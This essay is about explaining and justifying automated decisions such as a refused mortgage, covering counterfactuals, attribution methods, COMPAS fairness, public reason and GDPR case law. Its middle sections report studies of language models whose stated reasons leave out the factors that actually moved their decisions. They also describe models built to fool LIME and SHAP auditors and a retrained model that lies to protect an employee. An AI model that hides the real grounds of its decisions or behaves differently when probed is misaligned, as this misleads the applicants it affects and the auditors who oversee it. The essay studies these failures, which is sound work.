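A bank that owes a refused applicant an explanation could explain how its credit model works in general, or why it refused this application. Researchers call the first a global explanation, and it suits a supervisor who has to judge thousands of decisions. The applicant wants the second, a local explanation. Neither kind justifies the decision, since a bank can explain how it reached a refusal and still have no good reason for setting its limit at 10%.

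Suppose the vendor's model is a logistic regression with only two inputs, both in thousands of euros:

log-odds of default = −1 − 0.05 × income + 0.04 × debt.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a higher number means a higher risk. An income of 32 and recorded debts of 14 give log-odds of −2.04, a risk of 11.5%. The bank's limit of 10% is −2.197 on the same scale.

For a model this small, the formula is already a complete global explanation, because anyone can use it to work out anyone's score. It wouldn't help the applicant much, though, since it doesn't show the figures the bank entered.

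### Why this and not that

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. The applicant could have several foils in mind.

| The applicant's question | A correct answer |
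|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me instead of accepting me? | The risk was 11.5% and the limit is 10% |
| Why did it refuse me when it accepted my neighbour, who earns the same? | Your record lists debts of €14,000 and your neighbour's lists €5,000 |
| Why did it refuse me when another bank would have accepted me? | The other bank's limit is 12% |
| Why does my record list €14,000 instead of €4,000? | The data supplier put someone else's debt under your name |

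Only the question about the record would reveal the mistake. No analysis of the model could have answered that question, because the mistake happened before the model ran.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) takes a more exact version of this idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why one thing happened and not another, we have to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the other case. The applicant's extra €9,000 of debt is such a cause when we compare the applicant with the neighbour. Their income also raised the score, but it doesn't meet the test because the neighbour has the same income. Some philosophers doubt that every explanation works this way, but an answer about one case is still easier to produce than an account of a whole model.

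Miller also found that people don't expect a complete list of causes. They pick out one or two, and their biases affect the choice. For instance, the refusal also depended on the loan officer not opening the file, and the bank might prefer to leave that out of its explanation.

Explanations are also part of a conversation, so what the explainer says depends on what they think the listener already knows. The bank believes the applicant owes €14,000 and may assume the applicant knows this too. It may then leave out the figure, even though that would surprise the applicant more than anything else in the file.

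### Two explanations of the refusal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to explain why a system decided as it did. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led to an outcome and different values that would have changed it, with everything else the same. Ideally, it changes the values as little as possible. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 doesn't get a loan but would have got it with £45,000.

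For the applicant to get the mortgage, their log-odds would have to fall from −2.04 to −2.197, a drop of about 0.157. Each extra €1,000 of income lowers them by 0.05, so about €3,150 more income would be enough. Each €1,000 of debt raises them by 0.04, so about €3,950 less debt would also be enough.

The change in income is the smaller of the two in euros, but it may not be easier to make. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what those people can change.

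Another method, feature attribution, compares the applicant with a baseline and divides the difference in score among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant earns €45,000 and owes €10,000, which gives log-odds of −2.85, or a risk of about 5.5%. The refused applicant's log-odds are 0.81 higher. Income accounts for 0.05 × (45 − 32) = 0.65 of this difference and debt for 0.04 × (14 − 10) = 0.16. SHAP, a popular attribution method based on the Shapley value, would give the same figures for a model this simple if it treated income and debt as independent.

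Attribution explains why the applicant looks riskier than average, and income accounts for 80% of the difference. The counterfactual shows that a modest change in either income or debt would have changed the decision. The bank could correctly write that the high score was mainly due to a low income, but with the true debt of €4,000, the applicant would have got the loan on the same income. Debt would then have lowered the log-odds by 0.24 compared with the average applicant, instead of raising them by 0.16.

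Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out how to get a better one. If the bank gave only the smallest change, €3,150 more income, the applicant might seek a pay rise. But if the bank wrote that it had counted debts of €14,000 and would have accepted €10,050, the applicant could contest the refusal. An attribution could work equally well if the bank printed the debt figure beside it, because with either method the applicant can find the error only if the explanation includes that figure.

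Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual also describes only what the system "believes", which may not match reality. Both of the bank's counterfactuals accurately describe a model that was using a false record.

### Explanations that disagree or deceive

Attributions depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a recently accepted borrower who earns €33,000 and owes €5,000. Income now accounts for only 0.05 of the difference in log-odds and debt for 0.36. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but debt has gone from a fifth of the explanation to almost nine tenths. Both attributions are correct because they compare the applicant with different baselines. A bank that picks its baseline after seeing the results can choose which factor to emphasise.

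Explanation methods can disagree more when the model is more complex. LIME, another well-known method, makes many small changes to a case, runs the model on each changed version, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula can change depending on how widely LIME varies the inputs, and LIME may rank the inputs differently from SHAP.

A dishonest developer can also exploit these methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of a case, and many of these look unlike any real person's record, so a model can learn to recognise them. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build models that applied a rule based on race or gender to real people's records and a harmless rule to artificial ones. The explanations then often described the harmless rule. An auditor could still catch such a model by comparing its decisions on real applications, because the model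 must apply the biased rule to them for it to have any effect.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations added afterwards. A simpler explanation that matches the model in every case could replace it, and one that doesn't is wrong about some people. She recommends models simple enough to read, and she denies that they are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. One of her examples uses three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret.

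Her case is strong for credit scoring, where the inputs are few and meaningful. But the two-input mortgage model already meets her standard, and the refusal was still wrong. A readable model makes it easy to see how a false debt affects a score, but somebody still has to notice that the debt is false. Her proposal also doesn't help much with large language models, which have billions of weights and no readable version that can do the same tasks.

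### Are a language model's stated reasons the real ones?

A language model can explain its output in ordinary words, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before answering. Such an explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the output. Researchers can't yet read those reasons reliably from the weights, so they usually test the model's explanation with counterfactuals, changing the input and checking whether the stated reasons account for how the output changes.

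Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran such a test on loan decisions. They had seven language models act as loan officers and decide on 2,500 invented applications, in pairs that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or how formal the writing was. They looked for factors that shifted decisions but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. All seven models had at least one such factor, and these factors shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

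One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair, adding a sentence about religion changed the decision. The model's reasoning treated the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Neither version cited religion. An applicant who received the unfavourable explanation would have tried to pay off debts, although the debts were the same in both versions.

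Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift, and they leave it to others to judge whether a factor is legitimate. Their method also depends on other language models to write the variations, and some of these variations may have changed more than one thing. When they secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, the method still detected 85% of these planted biases, but it will probably miss some hidden factors of this kind.

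In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the most widely cited test of reasoning models. They added hints, such as an expert's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, without hints, and counted the pairs in which a model leaned towards the same answer to both. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of a certain salt flat in Argentina, reasoning from their hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued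 that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents. Such same-answer pairs made up 13.49% of the total for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning seems unfaithful three times in four by the hint test and almost never by the question-pair test, mainly because the tests count different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while the question pairs included many that gave the model no reason to go wrong. The hint test is more relevant to the refused applicant because it estimates how often an explanation leaves out an improper influence when there was one.

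### Newer tests of faithfulness

Young repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The reasoning acknowledged hints about illicit access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about the model's supposed earlier answers only 35.5% of the time.

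These figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, compared with 39% when Chen and colleagues tested it, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. The standard alone can shift the results, as in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), where three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

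Young also searched the reasoning texts and final answers for keywords related to the hints. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements. If a bank used such a model, a forum would need the reasoning text as well as the letter to the applicant.

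Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for trusting these explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had other models predict its answers with and without its explanation, and measured

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 ÷ 0.30). Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients whose records differed in one or two respects. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that self-explanations contain some information that an outsider lacks.

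But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Explanations that help on average can still badly mislead an individual applicant, who cannot tell whether theirs is one of the misleading ones.

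Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B kept misstating the range of a function that generates random numbers because of the names of the function's inputs. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

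Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help an AI predictor predict the effects of such changes. With any of the tools, the predictor did no better than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to a model can run it on the changed input. For a regulator investigating a bank's language model, this would be better evidence than the model's own explanation. But one run is not enough; *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input.

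### How training and instructions change the stated reasons

Developers and deployers can also change which reasons a model gives. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, trained versions of three models on rules about fairness, or on reversed rules that recommended self-interest. They then gave the models dilemmas that required an action and a reason. In one, an employee, Dave, was using company computers to mine cryptocurrency. The original LLaMA model revealed this because "honesty is the best policy". The version trained on reversed rules lied about it to spare Dave disciplinary action.

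After the reversed training, and with no special instructions, LLaMA gave self-interest as its reason in 85% of the responses that the researchers read and classified. Pixtral did so in about 65%, while Qwen still gave mostly moral reasons. Instructions had just as strong an effect. One system prompt, the standing instruction that a deployer gives a model, made even the retrained LLaMA cite moral principles every time, and an opposite prompt made the original LLaMA cite self-interest in 85% of responses. LLaMA's percentages each come from about 20 responses, so they show the direction of the change better than its size.

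Nguyen and colleagues deliberately set faithfulness aside. They argue that a forum judges the account it receives, not the hidden process that produced it, and that even a reason made up afterwards can reveal what a model's training has taught it to value. This is useful for tracing a bad reason back to the training data. But a forum must also establish whether an account is true, and a bank could make its system's reasons sound better by rewriting a prompt that the applicant never sees. The forum would therefore need to know which training and instructions produced an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a clear, consistent justification for a harmful action is harder to contest than a muddled one.

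### Whether explanations shift the blame

Many writers hope that explanations will make it easier to hold people responsible. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) fear that explanations added after a decision could make it harder. They argue, among other things, that we blame people partly for the reasons they acted on, so a system that gives reasons may itself look like something we can blame.

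Lima and colleagues also think blame could fall on the affected person. A counterfactual tells people what they could change, which makes them seem to be in control. If the bank writes that the applicant needed €3,150 more income, the applicant's earnings seem to have caused the refusal, when the supplier's mistake made the difference. They call this control an illusion, because the applicant neither understands the model nor can change it. They add that designers choose what an explanation contains, so they can use it to draw attention away from themselves. Users such as the bank could also use explanations to shift attention to applicants, but may themselves be blamed in place of the designers because they are closer to the decision, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

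In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), three of the same researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, tested part of this argument in three experiments with 1,153 people. In the first, an AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. The system either gave no reason, said she lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. The explanation about experience did not change how much participants blamed the system, its developer or the company using it. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system.

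These results count against the fear that giving reasons makes people blame the machine. They don't settle the more worrying claim about affected people, because the researchers did not ask participants how much they blamed Taylor. The researchers also did not test a counterfactual explanation, the kind most likely to suggest that she could have acted differently.

One reply is that none of this matters if designers take responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. The same year, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept all liability for its cars when they drove themselves. Kiener rejects accepting blame in advance, but a company can avoid his objection by promising to answer and pay, as Volvo did, without accepting blame for faults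 it has not yet committed.

Lima and colleagues agree that designers should take responsibility, since they usually have the most money to compensate people and the power to make their systems safer. But they doubt that enough designers will volunteer, so they want the law to set out each party's duties beforehand. In the mortgage case, the vendor's promise to take responsibility would cover how its model treats doubtful records, but not the supplier's false entry or the officer's failure to read the file. The supplier and the bank would have to answer for those.

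## Justification: giving reasons that make a decision acceptable

Unlike an explanation, a justification must give reasons why a decision, or the rule behind it, was right or at least acceptable. If the bank published its model's whole formula, the figures it entered and its 10% limit, the applicant could check every step and still not learn why a 10% risk is too high.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, fully transparent program that ranks patients for organ transplants. It weighs the right medical factors, but it also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Understanding this program would make patients trust it less. Conversely, doctors can justify giving paracetamol because long experience shows that it relieves pain, although nobody fully understands how.

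Babic and colleagues rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he thinks he may have an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting patients at risk.

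### Three things to justify

The bank may have to justify using a machine, the rule the machine applies and the goal behind that rule, and the refusal of this particular applicant. A good justification for one of these may not justify the others.

Sometimes the main issue is whether to use a machine at all. Researchers at Stanford built a model that predicts from health records which patients will die within 3 to 12 months. Babic and colleagues point out that explaining the prediction to a patient would not settle whether anyone should give patients such a forecast. A bank justifying its use of a model might say that the model is cheaper than experienced staff, or that it treats similar applicants more consistently. Applicants have more reason to accept the second answer, if it is true.

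A rule can also work as intended and serve the wrong goal. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

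In the mortgage case, no rule could justify refusing this applicant because of a stranger's debt. After correcting that mistake, the bank would still have to justify the limit to every applicant whose accurate record produces a risk of 11.5%.

### Where a 10% limit comes from

Suppose the bank gains 1 unit of money on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 9 on a default. If the risk of default is *p*, the bank expects to gain 1 − *p* and lose 9*p*. These are equal when

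*p* = 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

At a risk of 11.5%, the bank expects to gain 0.885 and lose 1.035, so it refuses.

This calculation counts only the bank's money. A creditworthy applicant also loses something if the bank refuses, such as the chance to buy a home. If that loss counts as 1 too, lending to someone who will repay is better than refusing them by 2 units instead of 1. The limit is now the point where 2(1 − *p*) = 9*p*, which gives

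*p* = 2/(2 + 9) = 2/11, or about 18.2%.

The bank would then accept the applicant at 11.5%, even with the false debt on the record. The model's estimate is the same in both cases, but the limits differ because a person decided how much the applicant's loss should count, if at all.

Counting more people's interests doesn't always help applicants. Borrowers who default may lose their homes and savings. If we count that as a loss of 9, the total loss from each default is 18 and the limit falls back to 2/20, or 10%. The bank could therefore defend its limit as a way to protect borrowers, even if its managers had thought only about profit when they set it. One of the main disagreements among philosophers who write about these systems is whether a reason thought of afterwards can justify a decision.

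### Reasons that everyone could accept

A bank and a credit applicant may disagree about what counts as a good reason. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) imagines a bank that defends its credit scores by citing the past success of machine learning, the science behind a psychometric test, or divine providence, any of which a customer might doubt. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards decide whether a reason is good enough, but if the customer's standards do, people with unusual views could object to even the most accurate and careful system.

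Binns's solution is public reason, an idea from political philosophy associated especially with John Rawls. It requires people who make rules for others to justify them on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Landlords who turn tenants away because of their religion can't justify their decisions this way, and neither can a rental agency whose scoring system reproduces the same discrimination from the landlords' past decisions. The requirement also limits complaints, so tenants whom landlords used to favour for their religion have no grounds to object when the agency removes the advantage.

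One objection is that democratic laws already apply public reason to these systems. Binns replies that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop. Making an organisation state its goals and the limits on how it pursues them may also reveal that it is about to break a law.

The objection that public reason leaves too much open is harder to answer. Anyone could accept that a bank should avoid losses and that it should not turn away good borrowers, but a bank could use these reasons to defend a limit of 10% or of 18.2%. Binns deliberately doesn't commit to one version of public reason, and it is hard to imagine a version that would produce a number. But the requirement rules out some limits, such as a stricter one for members of one religion, and it makes the bank say whose losses it counted. People can then argue about who should choose among the limits that remain.

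### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what the affected person needs. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model that rated teachers and used the ratings to decide whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, who taught maths, asked how anyone could justify using a measure they couldn't explain to judge people.

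Vredenburgh argues that people in this position lose the capacity for "informed self-advocacy", which involves having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them, and challenging mistakes and unfair treatment. This matters most in institutions that people can't reasonably avoid and where some have power over others. She includes private institutions that distribute important goods, so a bank could qualify.

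A right to explanation also requires that explanations be necessary to protect this interest and that the burden of providing them be tolerable. To show that they are necessary, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and knowing the score would not help them much unless the employer also had to say why it thought the test was relevant.

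Cost is a more serious problem. An explanation simple enough for most people may leave out what they need, while tailoring explanations to each person could be too expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, plus free help from experts, like the caseworkers who guide people through benefit claims.

Australia's "Robodebt" system shows how useful a general description of a decision method can be. It estimated what benefit claimants had earned each fortnight by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work received demands for money they did not owe. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing the details of the decision in their own case.

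This would not have been enough for the mortgage applicant, because the mistake was one figure in one file. But Vredenburgh accepts that people are owed more personal explanations when more depends on the decision, and mentions credit as an example.

Cordasco and Véliz object in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026 that explanations can make decisions worse. In some decisions, nobody can list the criteria beforehand, and the decision-maker has to discover what matters. Choosing someone to lead a new kind of project might be an example. Giving a true explanation that outsiders can check then conflicts with accuracy, whether a person or a machine decides. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require an explanation in particular cases. Their objection seems stronger for hiring than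 for lending, because a bank knows in advance that it wants to predict repayment, and simple models often do this well.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and recommends judging them by their outcomes. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* replies that outcomes are also a reason to require explanations. A more accurate system can still produce worse results overall if people can't oversee it properly. An applicant also couldn't learn from good average results whether their own file contained a mistake.

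### Explanation and legitimate power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the people they make decisions about. His argument has four steps:

1. Organisations use AI to exercise power over people.
2. Except in extreme cases, power is acceptable only if people use it for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to use it.
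3. They can't meet the conditions about procedure and authority unless the community is able to find out whether they do.
4. The community can find this out only if the powerful can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.

Lazar illustrates the third step with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter. Because no constable can prove that the town appointed them, Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them any authority.

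On this view, people can have grounds to object to how someone made a decision even if the decision is right. Babic and colleagues disagree, at least about what affected people are owed, which they think is a justification and not an explanation. They compare reviewing an AI decision to hearing a court appeal, where the appeal judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, not what actually moved the trial judge. By this standard, the bank could defend its limit as a protection for borrowers even if it thought of that defence only after the complaint.

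But Babic and colleagues admit that an appeal judge would want to know about a bribe. Discrimination can also be impossible to detect from a single decision. Suppose a lender refuses people from one ethnic group when their risk exceeds 10%, and everyone else when it exceeds 18.2%, and sends each person refused an argument that fits their limit. Every letter would contain a reasonable justification. Someone would have to compare the letters, or learn what rule the lender really used, to discover the discrimination.

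A common objection to Lazar's view is that human officials also invent reasons after they decide, often without realising it. If legitimate power depends on true explanations, much of what officials do would be illegitimate too. Lazar thinks this is too pessimistic about people, but his better reply is that the explanations he wants don't require knowing what an official was thinking. Officials can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike, and who authorised them. A forum can check much of this against records. The loan officer might sincerely remember considering the applicant's debts, but the bank's computer logs could show that nobody had opened the file.

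Others object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a mysterious treatment that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar answers that researchers can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want the same thing they do. People often don't have this reason to trust organisations that use AI to exercise power over them.

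Lazar's argument suits a tax authority better than a bank. He thinks private companies that merely operate with the public's permission must be able to show that they have it, but the stricter procedural standards may not apply to them. Vredenburgh's argument gives the mortgage applicant a stronger claim because it depends on how important credit is, not on who provides it.

### COMPAS and two definitions of fairness

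American judges have used COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

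Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because it meant the same for Black and white defendants. Among those COMPAS had rated as higher risk in ProPublica's data, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

Both sides had their figures right. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this is possible.

| | Group A | Group B |
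|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who were arrested again | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Share of people not arrested again who had been flagged | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

This system is fair by Northpointe's standard, because a flag means a 60% risk in either group, but unfair by ProPublica's, because harmless people in group A are flagged four times as often as those in the other group.

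Suppose the developer changes the system so that it flags 10% of harmless people in both groups and still flags 60% of those who will be arrested again. Group A now has 30 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, so a flagged person in that group has an 86% chance of being arrested again. In group B the chance is still 60%.

This conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *b* be the share of a group that will be arrested again (the base rate), *t* the share of those people whom the system flags, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags. The share of flagged people who are arrested again is then

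*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, this share is higher in the group with the higher base rate. The two definitions of fairness can therefore both hold only if the base rates are equal, or in extreme cases such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved versions of this result soon after ProPublica's article. The base rates are also open to dispute, because they are calculated from arrests, which depend partly on where police look for crime.

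A full explanation of how COMPAS works would not show which definition of fairness to use. Judges have good reason to want a flag to mean the same for everyone, and defendants have good reason to object if harmless people in their group are more likely to be kept in jail than harmless people in other groups. Both reasons appeal to equality, so both would probably pass Binns's test.

How the score is used matters, though. If a flag leads to detention, a mistake can keep someone in jail for months, so unequal rates of wrongful flags are very hard to defend. If it leads only to a text message reminding the defendant of a court date, a mistake does little harm. Courts may be able to avoid much of the conflict by changing what they use the score for. Detention also makes the score hard to check, since nobody can find out what a detained person would have done if released.

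Someone still has to choose a definition. Lazar notes that Northpointe's chief executive could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the company's engineers to adopt a different definition. Previously, only legislators or higher courts could have had so much influence. This is a strong reason for a public body to make the choice and defend it openly, even though no choice would satisfy everyone.

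### Whether a system can justify itself

In her September 2017 article, Dignum wanted AI systems themselves to represent human values, base decisions on them, and justify those decisions by how they affect those values. One method she suggested was to train a program to classify actions as right or wrong, as other programs learn to distinguish cats from dogs. Such a program learns from examples that people have labelled, so when it classifies a refusal as "right", it predicts what those people would have said but doesn't give their reasons.

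VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, comes closer to what Dignum wanted. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how the system uses logic software to derive each decision from written criteria and policies. With each decision, it gives the steps of the derivation, its assumptions, and the conditions that would reverse the result. A person can overrule an assumption and run the system again.

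A similar system at the bank could report that it had counted a default as a loss of 9 and the wrongful refusal of a good borrower as a loss of 0. This would be very useful to a regulator because it would expose a value choice that the 10% limit hides. But the derivation would prove only that the refusal follows from those numbers, and the bank would still have to justify counting the wrongful refusal of a good borrower as no loss.

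A language model could write a more persuasive letter about prudence and fairness, but the letter might not reflect how the bank reached its decision. Even an accurate letter may not help the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates explanations of denied requests, points out that an explanation can be faithful to the rules without giving people a way to change the result.

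In Dignum's defence, a reason is equally good whoever or whatever produces it. If a program produced the argument that the 10% limit protects borrowers from losing their homes, the argument would be as sound as if the head of lending had made it. Machines may well become good at finding such arguments. But the applicant also needs someone who will stand by the argument, answer objections to it, and change the limit if the argument fails.

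Baum and colleagues propose that people set rules for AI agents in advance. The agent produces justifications for its choices, which help the person who set the rules find mistakes, but that person remains answerable. Likewise, if the bank's software described a refusal as "responsible lending", the applicant could still ask the bank who decided that responsible lending stops at 10%, and why.

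## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

In the EU and the United States, the refused applicant would have legal grounds to ask the bank for reasons. The laws differ in which decisions they cover and how much an organisation has to disclose. An applicant may receive everything the law requires and still have to work out that the debt belongs to someone else.

### The GDPR and the dispute over its wording

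Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

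The duty to inform people falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data. Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must tell them about such decisions around the time it obtains their data and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, along with a copy of their data and whatever the controller knows about its source. The controller normally has a month to reply. People who get no proper answer can go to court or complain to the data protection authority, which can fine the controller up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

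None of these articles mentions an explanation. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introduction, does list an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the recital does not create a legal right to one. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, and lawmakers dropped the explanation that an earlier draft of Article 22 had included. Controllers must also provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before making a decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, they concluded that it requires only the same general description.

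Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system is neatly separable from explaining its decisions. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands the system and knows the input can work out why it made its decision. This works for the two-input mortgage model, but few people could do it for a model with hundreds of inputs.

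Wachter and colleagues had the stronger argument about the text, while Selbst and Powles had the stronger one about its purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considers both text and purpose when it interprets a law.

### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

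The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If the CJEU had agreed with SCHUFA, OQ might never have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

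An agency in this position therefore needs a contract, consent or a law that permits its scoring. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores. The CJEU did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it strongly, so it is unclear whether a bank that follows scores 60% of the time would qualify.

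In the mortgage case, the supplier sold a debt record, not a score, and the bank ran the model itself. The EU's data protection authorities have advised that a controller can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely approve a machine's results without any real influence on them. The bank might argue that its loan officer made the decision, but the officer never opened the file, so a court would probably treat the refusal as fully automated.

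The applicant's right to an explanation under the GDPR would therefore be weaker if the officer had read the file carefully and still missed the mistake, even though the refusal would be just as wrong.

### What "meaningful information" means

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

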